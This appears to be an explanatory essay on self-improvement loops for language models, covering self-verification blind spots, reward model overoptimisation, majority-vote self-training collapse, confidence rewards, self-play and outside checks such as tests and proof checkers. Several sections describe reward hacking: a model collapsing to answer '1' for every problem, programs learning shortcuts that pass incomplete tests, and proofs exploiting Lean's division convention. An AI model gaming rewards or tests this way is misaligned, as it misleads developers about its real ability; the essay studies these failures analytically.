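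$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%, on tasks ranging from simple arithmetic to multi-step maths. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

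Tsui attributes this mainly to training examples. In several ordinary collections of example answers, the median answer contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median was 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training, and fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76.0%. Every problem in the main datasets contained an error, so these figures don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

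A loop can avoid much of the blind spot by having the model check its answer in a separate prompt, where the answer appears as someone else's text. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a fresh session for this reason, although it does not measure the blind spot directly. Song and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both studied loops that stalled even though they already used separate verification prompts.

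A further test by Tsui suggests why. The main experiment used errors that the model had not made itself, so it could usually give the right answer. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made naturally and presented them as a user's text, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If a model rejected 10.8% of its own wrong answers and accepted every right one, filtering would raise accuracy among the accepted answers from 40% to just under 43%. Real filters can do better, because a model may be able to reject an answer that it cannot fix.

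Model judges may also show self-preference, scoring their own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. In a closed loop, every candidate comes from the same model, so the effect depends on the form of the bias. Adding the same bonus to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but let more answers past a fixed cut-off. A bonus that grew with the probability the model assigned to the text would favour its usual answers over rare ones, even when the rare ones were right. Measuring self-preference requires an independent standard of quality, because a strong model's outputs may deserve their higher marks. Tsui avoided this problem by comparing identical text, but measured failure to correct errors rather than preference between answers.

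### How selection finds the verifier's errors

Picking the highest-scoring answer favours both good answers and answers the verifier overrates. Suppose true quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier adds a random error of the same size. The best-scoring of 100 answers will have a score about 3.5 above average but a true quality only about 1.8 above average. With a perfect verifier, the chosen answer would be 2.5 above average.

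Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of a high score that reflects real quality is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

This is regressional Goodhart, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It makes selection less effective, but more selection never makes the chosen answers worse.

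For quality to fall, the verifier must go wrong in some more systematic way on extreme outputs. Suppose it scores 999 answers in 1,000 perfectly and gives the highest score of all to the remaining one, which is nonsense with a quality 5 below average:

| Answers sampled | Chance of picking nonsense | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.0 |

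This verifier would appear 99.9% reliable in a test on random answers. Only a test on the answers it ranks first would expose the fault. If a model learned to reproduce the top-ranked answer from each group of 100, nonsense would rise from 0.1% of its answers to almost 10% in one round.

Gao and colleagues call the systematic kind of failure extremal Goodhart, and they measured how it develops. Human judgements were too expensive for such a study, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model to score highly on each of these smaller models, the proxy rewards, and tracked how the larger reward model scored its answers.

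They measured the amount of optimisation by $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the original policy and the optimised one. Picking the best of $n$ answers gives a KL divergence of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so the best of 4 lies at $d=0.8$ and the best of 32 at $d=1.6$. True quality followed one curve for best-of-$n$ selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

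The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, quality peaks at $d=2.5$, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The second curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve to data with up to 1,000 answers, then checked its prediction on 60,000. This is better evidence than a curve fitted after seeing the results.

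Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the verifier's training data, it may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so could withstand more optimisation. By contrast, a penalty on the KL divergence made training stop improving sooner without raising the true quality reached at any given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

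The second curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality and found that the curve fit the results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature that misled training.

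Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much selection a given amount of verifier training can support. If the verifier has learned from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of $K$, they prove that the gain in true quality in their model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of the outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit arises because a divergence of $K$ is worth roughly a choice among $e^K$ answers. The second arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs. For every other output, the best guess of its quality is simply the average, so nothing can be gained by selecting it. Past the point where $K$ equals the logarithm, more selection has no information to work with.

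The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the standard of quality and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest quality reached grew with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, and both explained about 99% of the variation, but $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fitted the larger proxies better. The researchers added comparisons by increasing the number of training prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the experiment mostly measures how much training on more varied prompts improves a verifier on unfamiliar ones. It involved no human judgements or reinforcement learning.

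Their bound levels off, while Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, probably because the proxy in the proof scores every unknown output as average, which is the best it can do. A learned verifier instead applies the patterns it has learned to unknown outputs and may score some of them very highly.

### Which remedies repair the ranking

Recalibration adjusts a verifier's scores to match the observed frequencies. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number. This doesn't change any rankings, and Gao and colleagues note that rescaling their proxies had no effect on best-of-$n$ selection. In a loop that keeps outputs scoring above a cut-off, applying the same adjustment to every prompt has the same effect as moving the cut-off, since keeping everything above 80% on the new scale is the same as keeping everything above some other number on the old one.

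Separate adjustments for easy and hard problems can do more. If a verifier is calibrated where a share $p$ of answers are right, and it moves to problems where the share is $p'$, its confidence $q$ should become $q'$:

$$\ln\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a verifier's score assumes that half of all answers are right, a score of 90% should be corrected to 32% where the model is right only 5% of the time, as in the table above. Verifiers often need this correction. To keep training stable, Chen and colleagues trained models to check their own answers on equal numbers of right and wrong ones, and a verifier trained that way may score answers as if about half were right.

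Without an answer key, a loop cannot reliably infer $p'$ from the verifier's acceptance rate, because the verifier's error rates may well have shifted on unfamiliar problems. The verifier in the table accepts 14% of answers when 5% are right and it accepts 10% of the wrong ones. It would also accept 14% if no answers were right and it had started accepting 14% of wrong ones.

An ensemble combines several verifiers, and it can improve the ranking because their errors partly cancel. If each of $m$ verifiers has an error variance of $s^2$ and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average is

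$$s^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big)$$

In the earlier case, half of a high score reflected real quality. Averaging five verifiers raises that share to 74% if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, but only to 54% if it is 0.8. An ensemble can also use the lowest score from any member, which protects against outputs that one verifier overrates and the rest do not. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such methods reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the title of one of these studies that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

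Several copies of one model make a poor ensemble because their errors are highly correlated. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate school maths problems for two rounds. The debate used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

Using a different model as judge means the loop is no longer closed, and it helps to the extent that the judge makes different mistakes. Suppose 5% of candidate answers are right, two verifiers each accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the loop keeps only what both accept. If their errors are independent, 81% of the accepted answers are right, compared with 32% for one verifier alone. If the second verifier instead accepts half of the wrong answers that the first lets through, the share falls to 46%. Models that learned from similar text may share many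 misconceptions, and measuring the overlap requires problems with known answers.

Abstention means discarding answers on which the verifier is unsure, without reordering or rescaling the rest. Qi and colleagues discarded answers that split their model's verdicts, and the remaining verdicts became more accurate as they required more agreement. The results of training on those verdicts did not improve correspondingly. In the second round, a simple majority rule gave 40.4% accuracy on the test puzzles, while requiring 60%, 70% or 80% agreement gave 43.3%, 42.7% and 42.4% respectively. In the third round, the simple majority rule did best. Stricter rules leave less to train on and are likely to remove the hardest problems first. They also keep any mistake that the model makes confidently every time.

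Training for calibrated confidence can in principle improve both scores and ranking. Ask the model for a probability $q$ that an answer is right, and penalise it by $(q-c)^2$, where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share $r$ of the answers that receive this score are right, the average penalty is

$$(q-r)^2+r(1-r)$$

The first term is zero when the model's stated confidence matches the true share of right answers. The second shrinks only if the model separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 0.24 if the model gives every answer 40% confidence, and zero if it gives right answers 100% and wrong ones 0%. Chen and colleagues rewarded correct yes-or-no verdicts. That reward is the same whether the model holds a verdict with 51% or 99% confidence, so it does not encourage the model to report its confidence accurately.

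Either kind of training needs labelled answers, and the choice of problems limits what the verifier can learn. Chen and colleagues discarded every problem on which all the model's answers were wrong, because they expected little useful signal from problems beyond its ability. Their verifiers were therefore never trained on problems where every answer should be rejected. A self-improvement loop needs a verifier that can reject every answer when the model cannot yet solve a problem.

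## What happens when a model trains on its own verdicts

When a model trains on its own verdicts, the verifier changes along with the generator. A wrong verdict in one round alters the weights that produce the next verdict, so it can make the same mistake more likely. In the simplest case, majority voting, the model answers a question many times and the loop treats its most common answer as correct.

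### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version of this loop Self-Rewarded Training. Each training step takes 16 maths problems without their answers:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. Solutions that reach that answer earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.
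4. One policy-gradient update makes the rewarded solutions more likely.

The updated model then votes on the next 16 problems.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. On two of the sets, the model did about as well as one trained on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it matched that model at first, then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the level that training on true answers eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed, and by step 1,200 it answered practically every problem with a few incoherent words and the final answer 1. The self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped as accuracy fell.

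The collapsed model is an optimum of the training objective. With many samples, the average reward for a prompt $x$ is close to the probability of the most common answer:

$$\text{average reward}\approx\max_a\,\pi(a\mid x)$$

The true answer does not appear in this expression, so a model that answers "1" to everything gets the maximum reward of 1, the same as a model that solves every problem correctly. The training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient of 0.001 was far too small to prevent this. If the original model answered "1" once in a hundred tries, answering "1" every time would incur a penalty of at least $0.001\times\ln 100$, or about 0.005.

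Answering 1 to everything is also much easier to learn than mathematics. At 16 problems per step, the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had seen the whole set once. The decline must therefore have spread between problems, rather than come from repeated training on the same mistakes. This probably happened because rewarding an answer on problems where it won the vote also made that answer more likely on other problems.

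### The majority-vote ceiling

Suppose the right answer to one problem has a probability of 45% and leads the vote. On another problem, the right answer has 30% and a wrong answer leads with 45%. Many other answers share what remains. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what voting does to such a problem. If a round fully optimised the reward under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, measured from the current model, the leading answer's probability $p$ would change so that

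$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

A real update goes only part of the way. If each round doubles the leading answer's odds, the probability of the right answer changes as follows (in per cent):

| Round | Right answer leads | Wrong answer leads | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 62.1 | 20.7 | 41.4 |
| 2 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 96.3 | 2.0 | 49.2 |
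| 10 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 50.0 |

Average accuracy rises in every round, even as the model loses the ability to solve the second problem, and ends at 50%, the same limit as for sharpening. If training on one problem doesn't affect the others and the majority answer to each problem never changes, final accuracy equals the accuracy of the initial majority vote.

Early on, chance can change which answer wins. With 32 samples, an answer at 30% beats one at 45% about one time in six. After one round in the table, the trailing answer wins only about one time in 500, so a right answer that trails soon loses its chance to recover.

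This shrinking opportunity also appears in real training. Lin, Kuai and colleagues trained three models by majority vote and tracked how often the winning answer changed between steps (*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For Llama-3.2-3B on a set of 500 maths problems, the right answer made up 41.1% of samples while the winners were still changing often, and 3.3% once they had stopped changing. Accuracy fell below its starting level on 53.8% of the problems, and the model learned to solve only 0.2% that it could not solve before. Yet its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, much as the average in the table rises. The damage was smaller in stronger models, affecting 13.8% of problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B.

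He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a reward based on confidence instead of votes. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two of the other three problems and from right to wrong on the third.

### Can test-time training exceed the ceiling?

Test-time reinforcement learning applies the majority-vote reward to the test questions, without using the correct answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model write 64 answers per question for the vote and trained it on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a graduate-level science test.

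Zuo and colleagues report that models trained with the method exceed the ceiling set by their initial majority vote. After training on AMC competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was more than 20 points above that of its initial vote. The 7-billion-parameter model also exceeded its initial vote on every test they compared. Shafayat and colleagues compared votes before and after test-time training and found a much smaller gain.

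Zuo and colleagues partly explain this by what they call a "lucky hit". When the vote picks a wrong answer, most other wrong answers differ from it and so correctly receive no reward. On AIME, the vote initially picked the right answer to only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. *CoRE* (2026) gives the same reason why a wrong majority leaves some useful signal.

But training can move the model away from the right answer even when most of the rewards are correct. Suppose a wrong answer leads with 17% of the samples and the right answer has 10%. The other 73% are scattered wrong answers that correctly earn nothing, so 73% of the rewards are correct. Yet every rewarded solution is wrong, and training makes the right ones less likely. Accuracy is zero among the rewarded solutions and 10% among all samples, so the generation–verification gap on that problem is minus 10 points.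 The correct rewards could help only indirectly, if discouraging the scattered wrong answers improved the model's work on other problems.

Labels that improve along with the model are another part of the explanation for the gain, but probably not the main one. Labels can improve this way, since both average accuracy and vote accuracy rose during training. However, Shafayat and colleagues got similar results with fixed labels that the original model had produced before training.

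Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish an answer in the required form. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems in a graded set but 32.5% of those at the second-hardest level, so its failures on the easiest problems probably had a cause other than weak mathematics. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. If many of its first answers were cut off or badly formatted, the initial vote also understated its ability, which would make the ceiling look lower than it was.

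Transfer between problems can also raise accuracy above the ceiling, even without correct labels. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on those answers. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, but accuracy on two separate competition tests had improved. In another experiment, they trained on single problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, and the model began to solve two other problems. These were the same two that had gone from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model already tended to be most confident in the right answer to both, so a general increase in confidence was enough to solve them.

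*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that after training on AMC problems, a model sometimes solved problems that its initial majority vote had missed, possibly because related problems share reasoning steps, and sometimes lost solutions that the vote had found. A real model uses the same weights for every problem, so the ceiling is not a strict limit. Shared weights also allowed the answer 1 to spread across DAPO.

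### Rewards for confidence

Other loops skip the vote and reward the model's confidence in its own text. One such reward is the average entropy of the model's token choices, with the sign reversed:

$$r=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's choice at token $t$. A related measure, self-certainty, rewards the model when its distribution over tokens is far from uniform. A third measure rewards the model for giving the whole text a high probability.

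Rewards based on a model's confidence can rise without better reasoning. If the reward is the negative of the average entropy per token, a 100-token solution with an average entropy of 0.5 gets a reward of −0.5. Adding 400 tokens of repetition with an entropy of 0.01 each raises the reward to about −0.11. Rewarding the probability of the whole text favours brevity instead, because each added token usually lowers that probability. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token text has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token text has a probability of 0.003%.

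He et al. saw both effects when they compared five rewards on DAPO. The entropy rewards led to repetition, and the probability reward led to very short answers. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting. The researchers tuned the training settings for each reward, but nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even a run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

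Optimising confidence also makes it a worse guide to correctness. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared a model trained on self-certainty with one trained on checked results. Self-certainty training raised confidence in right and wrong programs alike, so confidence separated them less well. Training on checked results can distort confidence too. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained this way became more confident at key tokens in wrong solutions than at those in right ones. A loop that switched from checked results to confidence at that point would start with a misleading signal.

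Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, explain why confident mistakes do the most damage. Let $p_m$ be the share of samples that give the majority answer and $p_r$ the share that give the right one. The share of incorrect rewards under majority voting is

$$\text{reward error}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the majority is right}\\ p_m+p_r & \text{if the majority is wrong}\end{cases}$$

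In the earlier example where the leading answer is wrong, the error rises from 75% to 98% by round five. The model's most confident mistakes therefore get the most misplaced reward. Tan and colleagues tested whether the direction of errors matters by adding artificial errors to true rewards on an arithmetic task. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

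They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with several rewards. The table gives average results on six competition tests, in per cent:

| Reward | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of samples that agree | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Two-model ensemble | 37.5 | 52.8 |
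| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

Every reward computed without the true answers lowered pass@8, including those that raised ordinary accuracy. Rewarding each answer by the share of samples that agree with it did worse than a plain majority vote. This method should reduce the damage from a wrong majority, because the second most common answer also gets some reward, but it gives less than full reward when the majority is right, which may explain the result.

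The ensemble was Tan and colleagues' own remedy. They trained two copies of the model on different problems and pooled the answers, and the loop gave less weight to answers on which the copies disagreed. They then merged the copies into one model. As in any ensemble, mistakes that both copies make go undetected.

*CoRE* combines confidence with the relationships among a model's answers, so a small but coherent group of confident answers can outweigh a larger group. Across 42 combinations of model and test, it gained 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for majority voting. Its main advantage is speed, since it needed 54% to 70% fewer steps to reach majority voting's final accuracy.

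Self-judging can work on some tasks. He and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Countdown, a number puzzle, and had each model judge its own solutions through a separate prompt. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, then recovered, while true performance continued to rise. The researchers count this as an external reward because checking a solution is easier than finding one, but it is a closed loop as defined here because the model gives the verdicts. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both. Self-judging can therefore sustain a loop when the model can check solutions reliably, as it apparently could for simple arithmetic but not for competition mathematics.

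### When the model also sets the problems

In self-play for language models, one copy of a model (the setter) writes problems and another (the solver) answers them, so no one has to supply problems or answers. R-Zero and Absolute Zero work this way, but they score the solver differently.

Absolute Zero uses coding problems. The system runs programs to obtain correct reference answers, and tests determine the solver's reward. The result of running a program does not depend on the model's confidence.

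R-Zero rewards the solver for giving the same answer as the majority of its own attempts. It rewards the setter for problems on which the solver's confidence is close to 50%, and penalises repetition. A 50% success rate is a sensible target when answers are checked, because rewards vary most when half the attempts succeed. When answers are decided by vote, however, the same target favours problems on which the majority answer is least certain to be right, and it can also favour bad questions. For example, "How many months have 28 days?" might split the solver evenly between 1 and 12. The setter would earn full reward, and the vote would train the solver towards whichever reading won.

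As the solver's answers to each problem agree more often, the setter has to find new problems on which they still differ. These may be harder or just ambiguous, and the agreement rate does not distinguish between the two. The early peak and later decline in Wang and colleagues' run of R-Zero fit this account, but the run does not show whether the votes or the choice of problems caused the decline.

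Related systems use other methods to control which problems enter training. He and colleagues describe SeRL, which filters new problems with fixed rules instead of rewarding the setter, and CPMobius, which rewards the setter for changes in the solver's performance. A filter can remove duplicates and malformed questions, but it doesn't correct a wrong vote on a well-posed question. Rewarding changes in performance requires a sound measure of performance. If that measure were the solver's agreement with itself, growing certainty about wrong answers would count as progress.

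Running code solves the labelling problem, but it doesn't ensure that the setter's problems are useful. A setter could produce endless puzzles about obscure string operations, each with a correct answer and a suitable difficulty for the solver. The solver would keep improving at those puzzles but perhaps at little else.

### Remedies and the labels they need

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies for the collapse on DAPO. The simplest is to stop training when accuracy on a small labelled set peaks, which keeps the gains already made but adds none. For the labelled set, they held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems. Accuracy on those problems peaked at close to the same point in training as accuracy on the separate tests, so almost any labelled set of competition problems would have worked.

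Another remedy is to keep the labels constant by taking a vote over the original model's answers to each problem once and using the stored results throughout training. Answering 1 to everything then earns a reward only where the stored answer is 1, so this degenerate solution is no longer an optimum. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as Self-Rewarded Training. The method needs no outside labels, but the original model's mistakes are never removed from the training data.

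The third remedy is a curriculum limited to the easiest third of DAPO. In one version, Shafayat and colleagues chose the problems by the original model's true success rate, which requires labels. In the other, they used how often the model gave its most common answer, which requires no labels. Both versions avoided collapse over three passes through the data and performed nearly as well as training with true answers on the full set. The self-assigned reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left little signal to change the model. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might still cause a collapse. The version without labels also keeps problems on which the model is confidently wrong, so it works only if the model is usually right when it is confident.

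The curriculum mainly selects problems on which the model's answers agree, so its labels are reliable but the training signal is weak. R-Zero looks for problems that split the model's answers, which gives it a stronger signal than the curriculum but less reliable labels.

Using very few problems also prevents collapse. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems for 600 steps. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable, but in runs with 512 or more, the model learned to exploit the reward. With 32 problems, the model moved about half as far from the original as it did with 512. This explains why test-time training on a small test can be safe. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 30 AIME problems and saw it settle on one answer for each of nearly all of them, after which its samples all agreed and the gradient vanished. Accuracy stayed high because each problem had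 its own answer. The model also stops learning at that point, so a loop meant to keep improving would need new problems, which would bring back the risk of collapse.

Lin and colleagues use a method that intervenes on individual problems and needs no labels. It reduces rewards while the winning answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates once a contested problem has settled. For Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy over four tests rose from 24.1% with plain voting to 29.2%, though a competing method reached 29.6%. For Qwen3-4B, which had shown little damage, the gain was about 2 points.

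| Remedy | Outside labels | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | A small set | Adds no further improvement |
| Fixed labels from the original model | None | Keeps that model's mistakes |
| Easy problems, chosen by success rate | For every candidate problem | May only delay collapse |
| Easy problems, chosen by agreement | None | Admits confident mistakes |
| Very few problems | None | Learning soon ends |
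| Protecting minority answers | None | Cannot tell which minority is right |
| Ensemble of two models | None | Shared mistakes survive |

A developer still needs true answers to tell whether any of these remedies has worked. He et al. propose counting the training steps until fewer than 1% of rewards are accurate, as an efficient way to predict how well a model will learn from true answers. They say this needs no labels, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with the true reward.

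Developers can detect some warning signs without labels. On DAPO, the jump in self-assigned reward and KL divergence would have alerted a developer to a change in time to return to an earlier version of the model. But accuracy was already falling when the jump came, and in a slower decline the self-assigned reward may keep rising, as it would if the model were learning. The rate at which winning answers change is an earlier sign, because it falls before accuracy does. But it also falls when a model settles on the right answers, so a developer needs some true answers to tell whether the model is settling on right or wrong ones.

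## What outside checks restore and what limits them

An outside check can restart improvement after a self-grading loop stalls. Qi and colleagues' model gained almost nothing on logic puzzles from a third round using its own verdicts, but improved a lot when an oracle supplied the verdicts for that round. Loops with an outside check from the start have run much longer than the two or three rounds typical of self-grading. The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its coding scores over 80 iterations, and FunSearch drew about a million samples to find its programs.

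These loops are good evidence that self-improvement can continue past a few rounds. But a loop with an outside check improves at whatever the check measures, and every check leaves something out.

### What proofs and tests leave unchecked

A proof checker gives the strongest guarantee. It confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so unless the checker has a bug, it accepts no invalid proof, even if the model rarely finds a valid one.

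A proof checker cannot confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, dividing by zero gives zero by convention. The statement "there is an $x$ with $1/x=0$" is therefore true in Lean, where $x=0$ satisfies it, but false in ordinary mathematics, which is what the author probably had in mind. A loop that rewards finished proofs would make the model better at exploiting such mismatches if its problems contained enough of them.

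Passing tests shows only that a program gave the expected output on the inputs tried. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 100 random tests miss the fault 37% of the time.

A loop can exploit an incomplete test without the model ever seeing it. Suppose a program should find the shortest route through a set of towns, and the tests use only small maps. A shortcut that always goes to the nearest unvisited town happens to pass them all but fails on larger maps. Correct programs and shortcuts earn the same reward, so training favours whichever is more common at the start. The table follows the exact policy gradient on two such problems until 99% of programs pass:

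| Problem | Correct programs, before | Correct programs, after | Shortcuts, before | Shortcuts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 20% | 98.4% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Harder | 0.1% | 0.08% | 2% | 98.9% |

After training, test scores on the two problems are identical. On the easier problem, the gap in the tests does almost no harm because correct programs far outnumber those that use the shortcut. On the harder problem, the loop learns little besides the shortcut. So the same test suite can work well in early rounds and fail later because the loop has moved on to harder problems.

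Tests can also reject correct programs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems drawn from the benchmark that the Darwin Gödel Machine used. The audit found flawed tests in at least 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems it examined. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower. Even so, those 82 problems make up 16% of the set, and a model that solved every problem correctly could still fail that many.

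A faulty test of this kind can reward memorization. Suppose it requires a function name that isn't in the problem description. A good programmer would fail, but a model that had seen the original fix during training could supply the name. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems. A model trained on such tests would get no reward for many correct solutions, and a developer might mistake the resulting plateau for the limit of the model's ability.

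### Measured speed

A timer can still distinguish better programs from worse ones after they all pass their tests, because speed has no maximum score. But it does not show whether a faster program does the same job. For example, a training program that skipped half its data would finish early, so a loop that rewards speed also needs a test of the result.

Anthropic reports that, in a test it ran itself, its models sped up a sample of AI training code by a factor of about 3 in May 2025 and about 52 in April 2026. The results compare successive models built by Anthropic's researchers and do not show one loop improving itself.

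The gain on this task is also weak evidence of how much faster research as a whole would go. If running such code took 10% of a project's time, a 3-fold speed-up would make the project 7% faster, and a 52-fold speed-up would make it 11% faster.

### Training a verifier with reference solutions

Proof checkers, tests and timers cover a limited range of tasks, so a trained verifier that works elsewhere would be valuable. An answer key can teach a verifier whether a solution is wrong, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. Wu and Raghunathan start from the observation that a model which cannot find a flaw unaided often can when it sees a reference solution, because it then only has to compare the two. Their method, Self-Trained Verification, turns this into training data:

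1. The generator attempts a problem.
2. One copy of the verifier, the teacher, sees the problem, the attempt and the reference solution.
3. Another copy, the student, sees only the problem and the attempt. It writes a verdict with comments on any error.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the teacher, and adds a reward when the verdict is correct.

For a problem $x$, an attempt $y$ and a reference solution $y^\star$, the student $V_\theta$ minimises

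$$D\big(V_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)\,\big\|\,V^\star(\cdot\mid x,y,y^\star)\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{verdict}}$$

averaged over attempts. $V^\star$ is the teacher, $D$ measures the difference between two distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the loss for verdicts. Once trained, the student needs no reference solution.

When Wu and Raghunathan trained the student on the teacher's comments instead of its own, it did not improve. They think the student drifted from the teacher's wording at test time and had to continue from openings it had never practised on.

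The 14-fold gain comes from using this verifier at test time, with the generator's weights fixed. The generator answers, the verifier accepts the answer or explains what is wrong, and the generator revises, for up to 20 rounds. The table shows Qwen3-8B's percentage accuracy on science questions. The model had failed the hardest questions in all 32 earlier attempts and solved the hard ones less than 20% of the time.

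| Method | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Untrained verifier | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Trained verifier | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.9 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The 14-fold gain, from 1.5% to 21.0%, compares repeated revision with a single attempt on questions chosen because the model almost never solved them. The gain over the same loop with an untrained verifier is tenfold, and on the hard questions it is nearly fourfold. The comparison with larger models is also uneven, because they had no verifier to prompt revisions.

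The gains in mathematics were smaller. The trained verifier roughly doubled accuracy on the hardest problems, to 5.5%. On hard problems, it reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% for an untrained verifier. A trained verifier half the generator's size did nearly as well, at 26.4%.

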